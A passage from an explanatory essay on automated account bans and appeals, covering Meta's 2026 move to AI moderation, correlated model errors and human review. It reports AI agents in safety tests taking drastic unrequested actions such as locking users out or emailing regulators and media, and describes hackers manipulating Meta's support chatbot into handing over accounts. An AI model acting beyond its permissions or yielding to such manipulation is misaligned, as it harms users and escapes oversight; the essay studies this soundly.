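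To close the gap, a company could publish its target rate of wrongful closures, the number of closures, how many of them users could appeal, and the number of reversals, grouped by the date of the original closure. Companies already have most of these figures. The number open to appeal matters because if users could appeal only 2% of closures, reversals could never exceed a 3% target, however many closures were wrong.

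### Disputed removals on Reddit

Some Reddit communities publish their moderation logs, which record when one moderator overrules another, even if the user never complains. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million actions on posts and comments in 24 of these communities over the five years to November 2022. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators had taken conflicting actions. Almost half of these disputes involved a bot.

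In disputes where a bot acted first and a person last, the person had approved something the bot removed in 93% of cases. The study excludes removals that a person confirmed, so this figure isn't the share of bot removals that were wrong. It shows that when people overrule the bots, it is nearly always for removing too much. The paper also reports that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a person. That is hard to reconcile with bots being involved in only half of the disputes, so it isn't safe to conclude that most disputes began with a bot.

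The study treats the last decision as correct, although the last moderator can also be wrong. Most of the communities discuss politics or other controversial subjects, and all volunteered to publish their logs. None of the cases involved a closed account. The logs are still a useful model because they record corrections that an appeal count would miss. A company could publish how often its reviewers reject the software's flags and how often a second reviewer overrules the first.

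### Can better systems replace individual hearings?

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that regulators rely too much on individual appeals. She says lawmakers treat platforms as if they were courts, applying rules to one post at a time and correcting mistakes on appeal. In her view, this produces "accountability theatre" at the scale of social media. She thinks the decisions that matter most come earlier, when a company designs its systems, and that rules should apply to those decisions. Her proposals include annual moderation plans, compliance reports, quality assurance and audits.

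The Discord case supports her argument. Separate appeals would have treated one software fault as thousands of unrelated complaints, whereas once the company found the bug, it could unban everyone affected. The number of decisions also supports her argument, since spending ten minutes on each of the 630 million in the EU data would take about 58,000 people a full year.

Kate Klonick, the law professor who had commented on Mark's case, accepts in her reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. But she objects to the choice between appeals and systems. She argues that a system of moderation includes its individual decisions, and that treating them as the outdated approach threatens protections that users' advocates fought hard to win. She also doubts that plans and audits would avoid becoming theatre themselves.

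Some evidence supports that doubt. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for an extra quality check. According to a study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, the checks did not appreciably change how often those cases came back after a further appeal.

Even a good audit doesn't identify most of the people who were wrongly banned. In the example, the auditors found 80 wrong bans among 1,000, which implies about 8,000 among all 100,000. The company can reopen the 80 accounts, but it doesn't know who the other roughly 7,920 people are. It can find them without hearing from them if their bans share a searchable cause, such as a software bug or a wrong entry on a hash list, but it has to ask banned users about facts particular to them, such as a nurse's request for a photo.

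The argument from scale is also much weaker for account closures than for posts. Google disabled about 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. Spending an hour on each would have taken about 150 people working full time for a year, and many of those users would not have asked for a hearing.

Appeals can also help a company find faults that affect many users. When a user wins an appeal, the company should search for other accounts it closed for the same reason and reopen them without waiting for their owners to appeal.

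## When AI agents judge, punish and hear the appeal

Companies have started using AI for enforcement work that people used to do. A classifier only scores a picture, and employees or fixed rules decide what happens next. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read the written rule, the flagged post and the messages around it, and give a verdict with reasons. If the company connects the model to its account systems, it becomes an AI agent that can close the account, answer the complaint and rule on the appeal.

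### What a model can do that a score cannot

Engineers change a classifier by retraining it on new examples, but staff can change a language model's behavior by editing its instructions. If a company added the sentence "pictures taken at a doctor's request are allowed", the model could apply it to the next photo. A badly worded sentence would take effect just as fast for every user.

The bigger gain is that a model can consider context. It could have asked Cassio why he took the pictures, read his messages with the pediatrician and answered within minutes, without a stranger opening more of the family's photos. This weakens the objection that hearing millions of users one by one is impractical.

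In exchange, the company loses some control over how many innocent people it flags. It can raise a classifier's threshold to flag fewer of them, but a model that answers only "violation" or "no violation" has no visible threshold to raise. The company can ask the model how confident it is, but then has to check against known cases whether verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

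In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Levi and colleagues had language models and human reviewers judge whether advertisers would want to appear beside each of 1,500 videos. The human reviewers were more accurate than any of the models but cost about 40 times as much as the cheapest ones. Companies have since replaced those models with better ones, so the accuracy gap may have closed. The task was also much easier than judging a parent's explanation, so the study is better evidence about cost than about appeals.

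### Meta's change of system in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta also released an AI support assistant that can reset passwords, explain why Meta removed a post and show users how to appeal.

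Meta promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It also said people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against closed accounts and reports to the police. That is weaker than promising that a person will decide each case, because an employee who writes the model's instructions also plays a key role.

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, which draws on the Financial Times. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes the same target as covering nearly all decisions about posts and ads. It is unclear from either source whether the target includes appeals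 against closed accounts.

Meta cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to other work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). These figures cover the whole company, but some of the people who left had judged accounts and appeals. In November, unnamed employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" now ran moderation and that the AI often removed harmless posts, especially in languages other than English. One had tried to report a problem to a team and found that the whole team was gone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026). Meta had announced in March that the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Both claims could be true, since a model may work in a language but still misinterpret its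 jokes or slang.

### People who could reach only software

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta told her it had flagged the accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. A week later it rejected her appeal and said she could not ask for another review. In July The New York Times reported her case and that of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Hackers had seized Rodney's accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026).

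Meta never identified the post that had broken the rules, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, which retells the newspaper's report. A model that had processed the post could have identified it in a sentence, so technical limits do not explain why Meta didn't.

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September. She could reach only chatbots, which did not solve the problem, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). Her appeal closed within minutes. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, expecting to reach a person, but got another chatbot that closed her ticket. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays these details from CBC News. Ault suspects a hacker because she found a record of suspicious login attempts. Meta has not publicly explained the closure, so outsiders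 don't know whether it was a mistake, or whether a language model or an older tool made the decision.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. People Over Platforms, the group that started it, also offers account recovery services, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese article about the New York Times report. That gives the group an interest in the issue, although it doesn't make the demand unreasonable.

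### Checking Meta's 13% figure

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the newspaper that the new AI tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised.

If the second argument is true, those bans are not evidence against language models. That would still leave open who or what rejected the appeals. If the new models are more accurate, Meta could also use them to recheck the accounts that its older tools closed, and have people review every case where the results differ.

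The 13% is an average, according to the fuller statement in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, and an average can hide worse results in the cases that matter most here. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, and that reviewers get 4% of the easy cases and 14% of the hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 5%. An AI that makes 13% fewer mistakes has an error rate of 4.35%. It could reach that rate by getting 2% of the easy cases and 25.5% of the hard ones wrong. A parent whose medical photo is one of the hard cases would then be almost twice as likely to face a mistake, even though the average had improved.

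Results seem to vary by category, judging by Meta's own figures. In March the company reported that the rate of mistakes had fallen by more than 60% in early tests on adult sexual solicitation. If the tests are comparable, some other categories must have improved by much less than 13%, or not at all.

The total can also rise while the rate falls. If the AI acts on 15% more cases than people did, it makes as many mistakes as before, and beyond that it makes more. To let outsiders check the claim, Meta would have to publish:

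- what it counted as a mistake, and who decided the right answer;
- whether the test covered closed accounts and appeals or only posts;
- error rates for each kind of violation and each language, with the number of cases;
- how long the human reviewers had for each case, since a model that beats people with ten seconds may not beat people with ten minutes;
- how many decisions the AI now makes.

In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The share is tiny because it is measured against everything people post, most of which Meta never removes. A year earlier, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. Both figures could describe the same system. If Meta removed five million items a day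 and a fifth of those removals were wrong, it would make 90 million mistakes in a quarter. If people posted 200 billion items in that quarter, those mistakes would be 0.045% of the total.

### The chatbot that let strangers in

In May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI support chatbot to take over other people's Instagram accounts, including one belonging to the Obama White House. Meta first counted more than 20,000 accounts, according to Muncaster's *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026). Two days later the figure was 34,000, according to Europa Press' *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta* (2026).

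Ault could not get an account back from Meta's chatbots, while the hackers got accounts they had never owned. Giving the chatbot more power to reopen accounts would have helped her but might also have helped thieves, because a model judges a request largely by what the person writes, and an impostor can write a convincing story. Meta should therefore leave proof of identity to a separate check that the model can't skip.

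A hijacking can also lead to a ban. After someone else took control of Rodney's accounts, they were taken down over material she says she would never have posted. A company that lets thousands of accounts be hijacked should expect some of the owners to face accusations later, and should keep a list of the affected accounts for whoever hears their appeals.

### A judge and an appeal judge with the same blind spots

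An appeal helps only if it can catch what the first decision missed. According to Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, the Oversight Board had "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans. The Board objects to appeals that repeat the same automated process. Language models make this problem harder to notice, because a model handling an appeal can write a new, polite answer that repeats the original mistake.

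Using a model from another developer may help less than one would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so by chance they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different companies.

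Suppose a model wrongly closes 10,000 accounts and every owner appeals. If an independent judge wrongly rejects 10% of the appeals, 1,000 people stay locked out. If an appeal model instead repeats 60% of the original mistakes, 6,000 people stay locked out. The company's records would look more reassuring in the second case, because the appeal decisions would match the original ones 60% of the time instead of 10%.

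These were test questions, whereas an appeal can bring in new information. Even the same model that wrongly condemned a photo may change its verdict after reading the clinic's message. A shared blind spot is most dangerous when the user has no new information or the appeal form leaves no room for it. The company should therefore care more about giving the second model the user's explanation and evidence than about whether the two models differ.

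Users who lie can exploit the same openness. The hijacking showed that people will try to manipulate a chatbot, and someone who trades abuse images has good reason to make up a story about a doctor. The model can treat the user's story as a reason to look for evidence, such as a message the account received before the ban, but it should not reopen an account on the story alone.

Before a company relies on the system, it can measure how often the appeal model upholds wrongful closures. It could take 1,000 closures that it now knows were wrong, because the police cleared the user or an employee found the error, and have the models judge them again on the original evidence. The important number is how many accounts the first model closes again and the appeal model keeps closed. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either model.

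If several companies use the same model, a user could lose accounts with all of them over the same misunderstanding, even if the companies don't share warnings about users.

### Models that report users on their own initiative

So far, the company has chosen which decisions to give to the AI, but an agent with email or a command line can also do things nobody asked it to do. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's safety tests, describes such behaviour. Testers put the model into invented situations in which its users were committing serious wrongdoing, gave it the tools to act, and told it to take initiative. It frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the media and law enforcement. In one test, it wrote to regulators about a fictional drug company that had falsified its trial data.

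Nobody was harmed, because the situations were artificial. The instructions also encouraged the agent to act boldly. Anthropic warned that the behaviour could go wrong if users gave an agent incomplete or misleading information.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), by Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, examined what leads agents to report misconduct. They presented models from several developers with staged misconduct and found that reporting rates differed widely between model families. Telling an agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. Giving it a harder task, or more tools and a detailed workflow to follow, lowered it. A rate measured in one setting therefore does little to predict the rate in another. A moderation agent whose instructions stress the protection of children may be working under conditions close to those that produced the most reports.

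In such a case the user would lose nearly every protection described in the earlier sections. No reviewer would have looked at the evidence, possibly no one at the company would know about the report, and the user would have nothing to appeal. American law protects companies that report apparent CSAM to NCMEC, but it probably wouldn't protect a company whose agent emailed an accusation to a newspaper. Even if a model with 100 million users wrongly reported only one in 100,000 of them, the police would receive 1,000 false reports.

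In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the models to behave and which it uses in training. The company accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle, once a model has tried everything else. For now, it wants Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because the model's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes would be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still object, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel set up by someone with the authority to do so.

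Under this policy, a model that correctly recognises a planned murder but has no channel for raising it would not alert the authorities. The remedy is to build that channel. At OpenAI, trained staff decide which violent conversations to refer to the police, so the software can flag a conversation without itself reporting the user.

### Reversible steps for agents, irreversible ones for people

These cases suggest that an agent should be allowed to take only steps the company can undo, and that a person must decide the rest. The agent could hide a post, stop a user from sharing files or freeze an account, but a person would decide whether to close the account for good, delete its contents or report the user. The EU already requires a person to decide before a platform closes the account of a driver or courier who works through an app.

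The main difficulty is that a reversible step can become irreversible before anyone reviews it. On 17 October 2026, Meta's automated systems wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, in the middle of its national day of action. People could see the account again after about 90 minutes, and its administrators got back in several hours later, but the coalition could not recover the time it had lost that afternoon. The standard therefore needs a deadline based on what the user stands to lose. Wallace reports that Meta told Brazil's electoral court a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. That is feasible for two campaigns but probably too expensive for everyone. A day would be reasonable for someone's email.

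If nobody reviews the freeze in time, it should end automatically, except in cases such as suspected grooming. Otherwise a temporary measure becomes permanent through neglect, as nearly happened to the Discord users whose bans the system couldn't lift because of a bug.

Companies may also become careless with steps they call reversible. If an agent freezes ten accounts to find one offender, nine innocent people lose their email for a day. The company should limit how many wrong freezes it accepts, as it would for wrong closures.

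Decisions in the user's favour can also be irreversible. After a chatbot gives a thief control of an account, the company can return the account, but the thief still knows what the messages said. An agent should therefore be able to unfreeze an account for the person who was already using it, but it should require stricter proof before giving control to someone with a new email address or phone number, and a human should decide when that proof is doubtful.

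### Does a person still help if the AI is more accurate?

If Meta's 13% figure is right, replacing the AI's verdict with a person's would produce more mistakes. The standard can instead require both to agree before the company does anything permanent, so that the person can stop a closure but not start one.

In the billion-photo example, a human reviewer left 5,000 wrong flags out of 100,000. An AI with 13% fewer mistakes would leave 4,350. If a person then checked those and rejected 95%, about 220 would remain. A poor reviewer who rejected only 31% would still cut the number to about 3,000. The person will also clear some guilty users, but the company can keep those accounts under watch.

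The benefit of human review disappears if the reviewer approves whatever the model recommends. This is more tempting with a language model than with a score, because a language model can write a fluent argument for its verdict. The reviewer should therefore see the evidence and the user's reply before the model's argument.

Outsiders also need to know that a person made the decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording work that people and agents share. Each human approval becomes a signed entry in a log that nobody can alter undetected, and the log distinguishes an agent's refusal to decide from a timeout. New agents can run in a shadow mode, where their outputs have no real-world effect. The protocol is a draft, and a signature proves only that someone approved the closure, not that they read the file. But the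 protocol would at least have exposed a report like the one about William Lawshe, which stated that someone had viewed a picture nobody had opened.

### The cost at scale and in an emergency

Meta says it removed 4 million accounts in one year. A ten-minute human review of each would take about 400 full-time reviewers, or 800 if two people reviewed each account independently. At the earlier price of €5 a review, two reviews per account would cost €40 million in total, about 0.02% of the $201 billion in revenue that Meta reported for 2025. Meta can afford that, but looking at abuse images all day would still harm the reviewers. The AI could reduce that harm by describing each picture first, so that reviewers open it only when the description leaves doubt.

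The standard would be unworkable if it also covered the billions of accounts, presumably mostly fake, that Meta disables each year, because each billion would occupy about 100,000 reviewers. Agents would have to close newly created bulk accounts without human review. The company should use an account's age and contents, not the agent's confidence, to decide which accounts agents may close alone, because an agent can be confident and wrong about an account someone has used for 15 years.

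The rule is harder to follow in emergencies, because the urgent step is often irreversible. Freezing an account won't protect a child whom the user is about to meet, and a report to the police can't be undone. But there seem to be few enough such cases for people to manage. OpenAI made about 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or just over two a day, which a small team on call around the clock could handle.

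A company could let the agent send the report itself if a conversation suggests an attack within hours and no employee responds within, say, 15 minutes. The report would have to state that no person had reviewed it, so that officers check it before forcing entry. A company could abuse this exception by hiring so few people that the agent routinely reported alone. It should therefore publish how often this happens. A person should also review each of these reports the same day and send the police a correction if the agent was wrong.
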